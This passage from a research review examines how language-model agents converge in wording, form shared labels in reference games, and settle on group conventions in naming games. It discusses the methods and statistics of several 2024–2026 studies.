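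Their measure, convergence entropy, scores how well an earlier message predicts the words of a later one. For each token in the later message, the language model BERT finds the most similar token in the earlier message. A bell-shaped curve turns that similarity into a probability p, which is highest for a perfect match. The entropy is the average of −p log p over the later message's tokens, and lower values mean more similar wording. If the curve gives a perfect match a probability of 1 and the logarithm is natural, −p log p is about 0.05 for a token whose closest match has a similarity of 0.9, and about 0.30 for one at 0.7.

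| Distance between messages | Entropy per token | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.267–0.277 |
| 2 | 0.279 | 0.272–0.286 |
| 3 | 0.287 | 0.278–0.297 |
| 4 or more | 0.287 | 0.272–0.302 |

Similarity in wording decreases with distance and then levels off. The differences are small, and the intervals for neighbouring distances overlap, but those for distances 1 and 3 do not. Tomašević and colleagues conclude that agents match whatever is in their context and do not develop a lasting common style.

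The conclusion about lasting style follows largely from the design, since an agent without memory cannot retain a style. The link to the three-item window is less certain. The whole rise occurred across distances 1 to 3, where the replying agent could still see the earlier message, and there was no further jump at distance 4, where it no longer could. A gradual change of subject would produce the same pattern, because a reply deals more with the message just before it than with one three steps back. Running the simulation with different window sizes would show whether the distance at which the rise levels off depends on the window.

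Tomašević and colleagues also found slightly lower entropy between messages by different speakers (0.273) than between messages by the same speaker (0.279). The distance between messages could alone account for this gap. The two speakers alternated, so neighbouring messages always came from different speakers and a speaker's own messages were at least two apart. The gap therefore does not show that agents resembled their partners more than themselves.

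### Attractor states

In 2025, Anthropic reported that two copies of its model Claude Opus 4, talking freely, usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols with hardly any words. Researchers call such an endpoint an attractor state, a stable set of behaviours that conversations settle into whatever their topic. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for these states in other models and asked what happens when two models with different endpoints talk to each other.

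In 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, one agent supported a proposal and the other opposed it. The agents were either copies of one model (self-play) or two different models (mixed play). A separate language model turned each reply into 384 numbers, so that replies with similar meanings lay close together, and the analysis subtracted the average for each topic.

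In self-play, the models started close together and drifted apart, each towards its own region. The same pattern appeared when the agents had no sides to defend. As evidence, Ko and Geiping report a score that divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies. They treat values above 1 as separation, and every model's score exceeds 1. However, the distance between two sets of points includes the spread of both sets, so the score exceeds 1 for any data. Two models with the same set of final replies would score 2.

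A silhouette analysis gives better evidence. It scores from −1 to 1 how much closer points lie to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.066, and grouping them by topic gave −0.032. Random groupings rarely scored as high as 0.066, so the model does affect where conversations end, but only slightly. For five of the eight models, replies on different topics were also further apart at the end than at the beginning. The "attractors" are broad regions rather than single points on which conversations converge.

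Ko and Geiping compared how far apart two models ended up in mixed play with how far apart they ended up in separate self-play. Across 17 pairs, the distance was on average 23.6% smaller in mixed play. They also measured each model's pull towards its partner, where a value of 0.25 means that the model finished a quarter of the way from its own self-play endpoint to its partner's.

| Pair | Reduction in distance | Model with the stronger pull |
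|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% | GPT-4o mini |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.7% | GPT-4o mini |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.6% | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.9% | No clear difference |
| Nemotron 3 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27 on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, though the latter figure comes from a single partner and may reflect that pair more than the model. Nemotron moved considerably towards Claude Haiku, but the distance between them hardly changed because models also move sideways, away from the line that joins their endpoints. Most of this sideways movement was no larger than the ordinary variation between topics.

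Part of the reduction in distance may come from a shared subtopic. Two agents debating school uniforms may both end up discussing the cost of clothes, while their self-play copies have moved on to discipline. Subtracting the average for the whole topic of school uniforms does not correct for this. Pseudo-dyads, which here would pair agents from separate runs of the same debate between the same two models, would show how much similarity remains when neither agent has read the other's messages.

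The evidence on style is easier to interpret. Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, rate each turn. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation far more than any other model did, and its partners did so more than they had in self-play. In one debate about banning phones in schools, it asked whether the two agents had tested their agreement or were just reinforcing it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to make similar remarks. Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 led their partners into flattery. Across all the debates, the average rating for agreement rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, and rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06. In some debates, however, Grok's text moved close to its partner's while their positions on the question stayed apart.

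Convergence is also lopsided in conversations between people and models. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) reports that in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, ChatGPT moved towards its users' mix of word classes 95% to 213% more than they moved towards its own, across all eight languages studied. For nouns, the difference was 214% to 330%. Some of the difference in nouns probably comes from answering questions, since an assistant has to name the things a user asks about.

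### Repeated words and distinct meanings

Ko and Geiping also measured how much consecutive turns overlap in wording. They used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing for other words in between, and scores its length relative to the length of the texts. The score rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but only from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude. Vocabulary narrowed as the debates went on, but the similarity of meaning between turns stayed level or fell, and the conversations kept moving away from their opening topics.

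Stock phrases can explain this combination. "Your commitment to school safety is inspiring" and "your commitment to patient choice is inspiring" share five of their seven words, in the same order, but differ in the two that carry the subject. Late turns in the debates had many such frames, which an agent could fill with new content. The meanings may still have been close, though. All the turns in a debate concern one topic, so the similarity score may have stayed level because it started high and had little room to rise.

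Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, combined repetition and meaning in one score. They paired eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in every possible order and gave each pair one of three opening prompts: solve a puzzle together, outwit an opponent in a negotiation, or chat casually. This produced 5,760 dialogues of ten turns each. The score multiplies three quantities, so a low value on any one of them lowers the whole:

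- how evenly the dialogues spread over different kinds of conversation
- how few word sequences recur
- how much consecutive turns differ in meaning

Casual chat scored 0.247 on average, cooperation 0.163 and competition 0.155. Casual chats also contained more distinct words (1,699 on average) than cooperative dialogues (1,059) or competitive ones (1,163). Having a task seems to have narrowed the language whether the agents cooperated or competed, so a low score is poor evidence of cooperation.

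Pandey and colleagues conclude that cooperation brings both more repetition and faster vocabulary growth. Their table only weakly supports the claim about vocabulary. The growth exponent, which is higher when new words keep appearing as a text gets longer, was 0.604 for cooperation and 0.600 for competition, but 0.637 for casual chat. The CORE score counts any repetition, including an agent repeating itself, so it measures how monotonous a dialogue is rather than whether the partners converged.

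### Sentence complexity

Speakers could also match the complexity of each other's sentences without sharing any particular construction. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five collections of human dialogue and in written chats between people and various language models, but not in pairs of agents.

They scored each turn on four measures: the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree, the average distance between words that depend on each other, the share of long-distance dependencies, and a combination of depth and length. They divided each dialogue into eight phases and counted it as converging if the gap between the speakers was smaller in the last phase than in the first and had narrowed at least twice along the way. For a baseline, they shuffled the turns within each dialogue and applied the same rule.

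The clearest convergence was in 50 German dialogues in which one person explained a board game to another. On the combined measure, 76% of them converged, compared with 48% after shuffling. The explainers' sentences also became simpler over time. A small Japanese collection in which one speaker knew the topic better converged on two measures. A third task-based collection, in which one person guides another along a route on a map, showed no convergence on any measure. A difference in knowledge between the speakers may matter more for convergence than having a task.

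The evidence from everyday conversation is weak. Wang, Chen and colleagues count a collection as converging if any of the four measures is significant at the 10% level. If the four tests were independent, at least one would pass by chance about a third of the time. The two everyday collections each passed on only one measure, with p-values of 0.036 and 0.066.

The chats with language models did not converge on any of the four measures taken individually. In English, the gap in dependency length narrowed in 41.5% of them, compared with 47.2% after shuffling. Linear centred kernel alignment, which compares how the speakers' scores rise and fall across turns and across all four measures, did show convergence in both the English and the German chats. It can detect, for example, that a person's sentences grow deeper whenever the model's dependencies grow longer. Two speakers can score as increasingly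 similar on this method while one keeps writing much more complex sentences, so the result is evidence that changes in their writing are related in some way, but not that they reached a similar level of complexity.

Tests based on a shrinking gap would also work poorly on two copies of one model, because their sentences are about equally complex from the first turn and there is no gap to close. Kandra and colleagues avoided this problem in their data by giving the agents different styles at the start.

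### Turn length and loops

Longer turns can raise several of these scores without any adaptation. A long message contains more grammar rules for a partner to match, which is why Kandra and colleagues included the number of different rules in their regression. Convergence entropy divides by the length of the later message but not the earlier one, and a long earlier message offers more candidates for a close match. Sentence complexity rises with sentence length almost by definition. People do not reliably match their partner's length. In the human dialogues Blevins and colleagues used as a baseline, speakers matched length more than random pairs did in the conversations written for language learners, but not in the film scripts or radio interviews.

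Repetition is harder to correct for when each repeat makes the next more likely. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examined repetition loops in speech models that listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often a model repeated it over the next 20 seconds. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model repeated it. In one model, the word that dominated a loop had already been growing more frequent before the loop began.

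If text agents build loops in the same way, no sharp line separates a conversation that converges from one that breaks down, and results depend on where researchers set the boundary. Kandra and colleagues removed about 9% of their first set of conversations for looping. Four of their plainest personas looped so reliably when talking to themselves that the researchers could not establish baselines for them. Ko and Geiping kept the repetitive exchanges, such as a debate about school uniforms that ended with two agents thanking each other, and treated them as part of what defines an attractor. Removing loops may discard the strongest cases of mutual influence, but keeping them may lead researchers to count two stuck models as partners that have adapted to each other.

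## Agreeing on names for things: what reference games show

A reference game, such as the tangram game that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used, can show whether similar wording helps two agents understand each other, because the matcher either picks out the picture that the director is describing or doesn't. A debate about school uniforms has no right answer to check understanding against.

In the repeated version, the director describes one target picture at a time. The matcher chooses a picture, and both players learn whether it was right. Once every picture has been the target, the players repeat the whole set, usually four to six times. The pictures are tangrams, other objects that are hard to name, or photographs so similar that the obvious name fits them all.

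In the version that Jones and colleagues used, 10 tangrams came up five times each, and the players swapped roles after every turn. Between the first block of 10 and the last, human pairs shortened their descriptions from 20 words to 6, and their accuracy rose from 81% to 93%.

Some of this improvement could come from general practice at describing odd shapes. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), a study of 151 human pairs, gives a way to check this. If partners are settling on labels for particular figures, they should improve more on repeated figures than on ones they have not discussed.

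### Early results with models

Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 with vision, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. Each game had four similar photographs and six repetitions. When the models were directors, with GPT-4 as the matcher, none shortened its descriptions without being told to. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on and kept introducing new words. The two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA, mostly repeated themselves.

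Hua and Artzi then made the instructions more explicit in steps. When told to give only as much information as the matcher needed, GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages, though GPT-4 shortened them much less than people do. When told to make messages shorter every time, Gemini shortened its messages too, but all three models kept changing their wording. They came close to the human pattern only when also told to reuse words from their earlier messages and to stop changing a message once it could get no shorter.

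GPT-4 did better as a matcher, where it could follow another speaker's shorthand even though it could not yet produce its own. Given descriptions recorded from human games, it became more accurate as the descriptions got shorter, much as human matchers do.

### GPT-5 pairs and human pairs

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5 (August 2025 version) with people in a longer game. Their human data came from KTH Tangrams, a collection of spoken games by 42 pairs, with 3,288 rounds. Each board had 20 coloured pieces, one of them highlighted for the player describing it. A correct guess earned a point, after which the piece moved to a new place and the players swapped roles. A wrong guess lost two points, and the round continued.

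Human players choose a piece by clicking on it. Agents cannot click, so the researchers marked every piece with a random two-letter tag. When the guessing agent was ready to choose, it had to write "I know the answer!", and a program then prompted it for the tag. The program ended the session as soon as an agent mentioned a tag at any other time, because that would have given the answer away. The agents kept all earlier messages and boards in their context. In total, 45 pairs of agents played 905 rounds.

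People found the right piece in 99.8% of rounds and agents in 95.0%. Human pairs took 3.93 turns per correct guess in their first 20 rounds and 2.56 over whole sessions. Agents took 2.03 turns over both periods, and Wang and colleagues interpret this lack of change as a failure to benefit from shared history.

The turn counts are weak evidence for this, because agents had almost no room to improve. Agents needed at least two turns to complete a round successfully, a description and "I know the answer!". Human guessers could click without speaking, and did so in 31% of rounds.

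Description length is better evidence. People's descriptions averaged 29 words the first time a piece was the target and 15 the second time, while agents' descriptions only fell from 72 to 69. Near the end of their sessions, people used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while agents used about 90% as many.

Wang and colleagues also report that agents failed more often in later rounds, where accumulated history should matter most. However, 45 agent rounds failed, and all 45 sessions ended because an agent mentioned a tag, so the failed rounds seem to be those in which an agent broke the rule against mentioning tags. These rounds lasted 6.6 turns on average, calculated from the published totals, so the agents had probably run into difficulty before one broke the rule.

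A failure that ends a session is always its last round, so comparing rounds within a session exaggerates the trend. Failures still rise in the raw counts, from 3.7% of the first 20 rounds to 8.2% of later rounds. The agents may have lost track of the pieces, or of the rule about tags as their context grew.

### Removing shared history with pseudo-dyads

If both agents in a dyad call a piece a "lime-green three-pronged crown", one may have picked up the phrase from the other, or each may be describing what it sees. Wang and colleagues used pseudo-dyads to separate these explanations.

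To build a pseudo-dyad, the researchers took a round from one real dyad and searched another dyad's session for a round with the same target, at most two rounds earlier or later. Where possible, the two rounds also had a similar number of turns and the same outcome. The researchers combined them as if the speakers had been partners, then moved on to the next round. Both speakers had experience of the game and the target, but not with each other. The procedure produced 20 agent pseudo-dyads with 238 rounds and 21 human ones with 204.

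Wang and colleagues then looked for words and phrases that both speakers in a pair had used. They grouped close variants, such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape", into a single "lexical core", and counted the turns that contained at least one of the pair's cores.

| | People | GPT-5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a shared core, real dyads relative to pseudo-dyads | 6.85 | 1.26 |
| 95% interval | 6.51–7.20 | 0.99–1.61 |
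| Distinct shared cores per 1,000 words, real dyads | 7.4 | 26.3 |
| Distinct shared cores per 1,000 words, pseudo-dyads | 1.8 | 18.4 |

(The last two rows are calculated from the published totals.)

An odds ratio of 1 would mean shared history made no difference. The human ratio is far above 1, while the agents' interval just includes 1. On average, 97.9% of agents' turns contained a shared core in real dyads and 98.2% in pseudo-dyads.

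The test could hardly have detected an effect of history in agents because their overlap was so high. Agents' turns averaged 59 words, compared with 7 for people, and two 59-word descriptions of the same green crown will almost certainly share some wording. Only about ten of the 508 turns in agent pseudo-dyads lacked a shared core. Because the comparison depends on those few turns, the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

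When Wang and colleagues counted how much the speakers shared, instead of whether they shared anything, they found a modest gap between real and pseudo agent dyads in the middle rounds. The rates per 1,000 words also differ, but this measure favours real dyads because their longer sessions gave them more chances to repeat each other. History seems to have affected the agents' wording slightly and people's wording much more.

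The human effect is probably smaller than 6.85. Real human dyads played 78 rounds on average, and their pseudo-dyads had about 10, so the real ones had far more time to build up shared cores. The matching was also looser for people, whose pieces only had to share an outline and could differ in colour or size, whereas agents in a pseudo-dyad had described exactly the same piece. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap, since the human pseudo-dyads shared only 14 expressions in over 6,000 words.

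The design limits what the results say about agents in general:

- Long messages cost the agents nothing. Wang and colleagues kept close to the human instructions, which allowed players to talk as much as they wanted, but people find talking an effort anyway. The researchers point out that agents could have written long descriptions and still borrowed more from a real partner than from a stranger. That is true, but their main measure was too close to its maximum to show it.
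- Because sessions ended at the first rule breach, each piece was the target only 1.72 times on average for agents, compared with 3.93 for people. This limits what the study can say about later rounds, although people had already halved their descriptions by the second mention.
- All the agents were copies of GPT-5 with one combination of settings, which the researchers chose because it did best in a pilot.
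- All the boards came from one human session, so every agent dyad described the same 20 pieces.

### Why studies of model pairs disagree

In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, pairs of GPT-5 agents got only 56% of guesses right in the first block. They reached 86% in the second and 99% by the fourth, overtaking human pairs. The agents received the same instructions as human players, apart from details of how to format answers.

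*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared human pairs with pairs of agents using GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. In each pair, a director described 12 baskets to a partner over four rounds, and the two could exchange as many messages as they liked. The accuracy of the 32 human pairs rose from 80% to over 90%, while that of the 18 agent pairs fell from 92% to 77%. Some agent directors began describing the baskets in the wrong order, or added new details to a description that had already worked.

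| | Wang and colleagues | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and reasoning effort | GPT-5, high | GPT-5, low | GPT-5.2, none |
| Pictures | 20 coloured tangram pieces | 10 humanoid tangrams | 12 baskets |
| Roles | Swapped after a correct guess | Swapped every turn | Fixed |
| Images from earlier rounds | Kept in context | Kept in context | Not shown again |
| Accuracy of agent pairs | 96% in the first 20 rounds, 95% overall | 56%, rising to 99% | 92%, falling to 77% |
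| Length of agents' descriptions | 72 words, then 69 at the second mention | 58 words, then 56 in the last block | No significant change |

In all three studies, agents kept their descriptions long, even in the basket game, where the prompt included an instruction to be concise. None of the prompts included an instruction to shorten descriptions from round to round. The studies' results differ on whether a shared history makes agents more accurate.

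The result from Jones and colleagues is the clearest evidence that agents can agree on names through interaction. Two copies of the same model misunderstood 44% of each other's first descriptions, so their shared training had not given them a ready-made set of names. Directors also repeated more of a description if it had worked the last time. The agents in the study by Wang and colleagues had less to learn, because with coloured pieces and high reasoning effort they nearly always succeeded from the start.

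Several features of the basket game could explain why accuracy fell there. The agents could read old descriptions but could no longer see the baskets those descriptions referred to. Zeng and colleagues also switched off reasoning to keep replies fast for human partners. They ran follow-up tests with reasoning on, at most twice per condition, and agent pairs finished at 92% or 100% accuracy.

Researchers from both teams then worked together to find out why their results differed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 five-round sessions of the basket game with pairs of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 agents. Half the sessions used an "implicit" prompt, which told the director to be concise but informative. The other half used an "explicit" prompt, which required descriptions to be as short as possible, with just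 one or two words in later rounds.

Under the implicit prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs averaged 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs averaged 710, and both counts fell only modestly over the session. The explicit prompt cut these averages by 63% and 76%, respectively. With that prompt, GPT-5.5 directors used about five words per basket in the first round and fewer than three in the last, with labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye". By then they were fully reusing their previous wording, and accuracy was 97.5%. GPT-5.2 pairs finished at 92.5%, and their shorter labels may have reduced their accuracy somewhat.

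Zeng, Paige and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies disagreed because of their prompts, not their tasks or model versions. This can explain the difference in length under the studies' prompts, but not the difference in accuracy. Jones and colleagues' agents reached 99% accuracy with their ordinary prompt, before being told to be brief, and accuracy in the joint study was high under both prompts.

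A better explanation for accuracy is that the joint study kept the images from earlier rounds and marked which guesses had been right, so agents could connect an old description to a basket. This explanation is likely but untested, because the researchers also changed how the matcher saw its own progress and did not run a version without the old images.

The prompts differed in more than their advice on length. Before each message, the implicit version required the director to list the basket's distinctive features and the baskets the matcher might confuse with it. An agent that has just written such a list may well put most of it into the description. Zeng, Paige and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the whole difference to the instruction to be brief.

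### Training models to shorten their references

Researchers can train a model to shorten its references instead of asking for brevity in a prompt. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used software to search 2,000 television series scripts for things that characters mentioned first with a long phrase and later with a shorter one. For example, a character might say "the doctor from the night shift" and later "the doctor", which is the behaviour the researchers wanted.

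They turned these cases into about 21,000 preference pairs. A preference pair contains two continuations of the same text, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more likely. In about half the pairs, the better continuation used the short phrase for a later mention, and the worse one repeated the long phrase. The other half taught the models to use the long phrase the first time, when a listener would not yet understand the short one. The models also learned to write a special marker before anything they had mentioned earlier.

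In a reference game without pictures, a director described one of four related household items, such as a dustpan, without using its name. Each item came up six times, and GPT-4o mini was the matcher. Over the game, the trained version of Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) shortened its descriptions by 26%, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and that of Llama 3.1 (8 billion) by 14%, from 48.4 to 41.6. Without this training, the models that Hua and colleagues tested often wrote longer descriptions as the game went on. Both trained models also became more accurate and introduced fewer new words, although neither had been trained on reference games.

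The gain also appeared in a more practical task, answering questions about a document. The trained Gemma used a more concise phrase than the original Gemma in 121 of 481 cases and a less concise one in 45. Most of the rest were ties. The training had little effect on scores in a test of general ability, where Gemma gained 0.2 points and Llama lost 0.8.

People still did better, ending with descriptions of 17.3 characters. This figure leaves out the 35.5% of the 200 human speakers who kept changing their descriptions. Hua and colleagues think these speakers misunderstood the instructions, but even so, not everyone who plays the game follows the usual human pattern.

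The scripts gave the models examples of shortening to imitate, but Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) used none in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. A director and a matcher, both based on Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), played simulated games in which the director produced four descriptions of each target. For training, they ranked the shortest description that led the matcher to the right picture above any that were longer or failed.

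The director learned to shorten its descriptions as a game went on, even though this training signal never compared a description with earlier ones in the same game. Early in a game, the shortest description that works may be fairly long. Later, the matcher has already seen longer descriptions of the same picture, so a shorter one is enough. A director trained to find the shortest successful description therefore benefits from using the history.

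Vaduguru and colleagues tested the trained director with human matchers. Over a game, its messages became 41% shorter for photographs and 29% shorter for tangrams, and its partners became more accurate with both. People also responded faster to it than to versions that had not learned to be brief.

Both parts of the training signal, success and brevity, were necessary. A director trained only for success wrote messages that grew 7% longer over the game. When the director was trained only for brevity, its matcher (here GPT-5 mini) did little better than chance. The result supports Jones and colleagues' argument that models can use shared history but ordinarily have no incentive to write shorter messages.

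### People with a model as partner

Short messages are not enough to make a person and a model work well together. In Jones and colleagues' game, pairs of a person and a GPT-5 agent started at 54% accuracy, about the same as pairs of agents, and reached only about 70% by the last block. When the researchers told GPT-5 to use analogies and be brief, its messages became as short as those of human pairs. Accuracy improved slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs, who still reused more of each other's wording.

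Two agents given the same prompt did very well, although Jones and colleagues had refined the prompt on agent pairs and had not planned that comparison. The results suggest that shared labels depend more on seeing and dividing up the figures in similar ways than on tracking a partner's beliefs. With the ordinary prompt, 5% of descriptions by agent pairs relied on analogies such as "the ice skater", compared with 68% for human pairs.

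People also change their own behaviour when they play with a model. Jones and colleagues found that people wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for other people. *Human Alignment* (Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a word game with no pictures. In each round, two players wrote a word at the same time and then saw both words. They had up to 16 rounds to write the same word, and they could not reuse a word.

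Twenty people played with each other and with GPT-4o. The researchers told them whether their partner was a person or an AI, but this was false in half the conditions. Human pairs needed an average of 6.4 rounds and pairs with GPT-4o needed 8.4, although the share of games that ended in a match did not differ significantly. With GPT-4o, people chose words less closely related to their partner's last word. What they had been told made no detectable difference, so they seem to have been reacting to how GPT-4o played.

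Cazalets and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o moved towards people's words more than a human partner would, and that people responded by staying near their own words and letting it adapt to them. The data only partly support this, because people did move less towards their partner, but their words were not significantly closer to their own previous ones. The tests also treated 228 games as independent, although the same 20 people played them, so the p-values overstate how certain the differences are.

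### Which human predictions hold for agents

Research on people predicts that partners will understand each other better as their shared history grows. Agents do when their first descriptions often fail and they can still see what those descriptions referred to. Agents also reuse each other's words, as predicted, but they use much of the same wording even with no shared history.

Contrary to the prediction, agents do not shorten their descriptions by default, but they do when explicitly prompted to or when training favours it. This is consistent with Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's view that people shorten theirs to save effort.

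There is no good evidence yet that agents form conceptual pacts. The pseudo-dyads suggest that most of the overlap in agents' wording comes from their shared training and looking at the same pieces. The low accuracy in Jones and colleagues' first block shows that this overlap does not guarantee understanding. Agents seem to need their history mainly to learn which figure a description refers to, and much less to choose their words.

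None of these experiments replaced the director's partner partway through a game while keeping the director's history, so they cannot distinguish a pact from simple repetition. GPT-5.5's short labels under the explicit prompt would make such a test practical. After four rounds, researchers could pair the director with a new matcher that has never seen the baskets, and tell the director so. If "bunny red eye" was a pact with the old partner, the director should go back to a fuller description instead of writing only the label.

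## How a convention spreads through a group of agents

A group's convention has to work between any two members, including members that have never met, while the two partners in a reference game only have to understand each other. Researchers use the naming game to study how conventions form. In this game, members of a group meet in random pairs and try to use the same name.

### The naming game

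In the classical naming game, simulated players follow fixed rules, and each keeps a list of names. At every step, a speaker sends a listener a random name from its list, or a new name if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both delete all their others. If not, the listener adds it. Names pile up at first, then the lists begin to overlap, and finally one name quickly takes over. As De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, a group of N players needs a number of steps proportional to N^(3/2) to agree. A group four times as large needs about eight times as many steps, or twice as many per player.

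Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replaced the players with agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Two agents at a time each chose a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they differed. The prompt described a game with one partner and never mentioned a group. It showed each agent its last five rounds and told it to maximise its own points.

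The researchers measured how often an agent running Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, chose Q or M after each likely opening. Readers can use those figures to follow four agents by hand. The percentages below are the probability of each choice, given what the agent remembers.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 picks Q (49%) | Agent 2 picks M (51%) | No match |
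| 2 | Agent 3 picks M (51%) | Agent 4 picks M (51%) | Match |
| 3 | Agent 1 picks M (95%) | Agent 3 picks M (99%) | Match |
| 4 | Agent 2 picks Q (99.5%) | Agent 4 picks M (99%) | No match |
| 5 | Agent 1 picks M (100%) | Agent 2 picks M (85%) | Match |
| 6 | Agent 3 picks M (99.9%) | Agent 4 picks Q (84%) | No match |

The results of the first two pairings are nearly random. After that, an agent that has matched its partner nearly always repeats the name it used, and one that has just failed to match usually switches to its partner's name. Agents 3 and 4 happened to match on M, which gave M a lead. Agent 4 then switched to Q after being paired with agent 2, but its next partner used M, so agent 4 will probably switch back. As more agents use a name, the others encounter it more often, so its lead grows.

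A lead for Q would have been weaker. If agents 3 and 4 had matched on Q, agent 1 would have failed twice and last met Q, just as agent 2 had failed twice and last met M before pairing 5. Agent 1 would then have picked Q only 45% of the time, whereas agent 2 picked M 85% of the time.

### Consensus and group bias

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the game with groups of 24 agents and ten names. Each group was made up of copies of one model: Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version). All four models reached consensus, and all but Llama 2 did so by about the fifteenth population round. That is roughly 30 games per agent if a population round means 24 pairings, as it does in the researchers' later work. With Llama 3, groups of 200 agents agreed at a similar speed, and agents still reached agreement with a list of 26 names.

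If the names are interchangeable, groups should settle on each equally often. The test of this used only two names, Q and M, with 40 groups per model. The table also shows how many agents it took to overturn each name once a group had settled on it.

| Model | Single agents choosing M first | Groups settling on M | Minority that overturned M | Minority that overturned Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
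| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None needed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

In none of the models did the agents' first choices differ significantly from an even split between Q and M, yet groups of three of the models settled on M almost every time. An undetected initial preference for M cannot explain Llama 3's result, because its agents chose Q slightly more often at first. The evidence of bias is much weaker for Claude, whose groups split 26 to 14. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The bias also depends on the names. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J instead, they settled on F in 24 of 40 runs, which is compatible with chance.

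Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that appears even when individual agents have none. Individual agents are unbiased when their memories are empty, but once they have a history, their choices are lopsided, as the 85% and 45% in the worked example show. The bias is in how each copy of the model responds to its history, and interaction supplies the histories that reveal it. An experimenter could therefore discover the bias by giving a single agent an invented history.

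Other models do not always reach consensus. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with 12 open models, mostly small. Ten usually formed a convention, and two, Qwen1.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, never did. Small changes to the prompt could reverse these results. Llama 3.1 8B always formed a convention when its agents had a self-interested persona, while Phi-3 mini stopped forming one when its persona appeared as a table instead of a sentence.

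De Nobili and colleagues tried to explain such differences with two rates. They kept the classical game but had a language model decide whether the listener accepted a name. Let π be the probability that it accepts a name already on its list, and φ the probability that it accepts one that is not. When two names remain, their theory predicts movement towards consensus if

3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

Under the classical rules, a listener always accepts a familiar name (π = 1) and never accepts an unfamiliar one (φ = 0), which easily meets the condition. A listener that never accepts unfamiliar names would still meet it if it recognised familiar ones more than a third of the time. Llama 3.1 8B often accepted unfamiliar names at high temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, and this slowed consensus. Phi-3 14B instead rejected many names it already had. According to the abstract, groups always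 reached consensus, but at the lowest temperature, groups of 150 Phi-3 agents had not done so by the end of the simulation.

### Overturning a convention

A committed minority is a set of agents that use a rival name whatever their partners do. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with human participants in which a minority of about 25% was enough to overturn an established convention. In theoretical models, the threshold ranges from 10% to 40%.

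For agents, the share of the group that had to be committed to a new name to overturn the old one ranged from 2% to 67%. The favoured name was usually harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 groups that started in full agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents. The figures for Llama 3 are not directly comparable with the others, because its groups were larger, its agents remembered three rounds instead of five, and the researchers ran each test only three times.

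Bin Tareaf also found that the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention varied widely between models. Among the nine models that formed conventions and took part in this test, the smallest minority that succeeded was 20% for two models, 30% for two and 40% for three. The other two kept their convention even against a 40% minority. He tested only a few minority sizes, so these figures are rough.

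All these groups consisted of copies of one model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when naming games mixed different models from the same family, the stronger model's convention took over. It tested seven families, and suggests that this happens because models choose the name most common in their memory and larger models do so more consistently. A consistent model may therefore influence a mixed group somewhat as a committed minority does, even though nobody told it to stick to one name.

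### Whether agents recall the game

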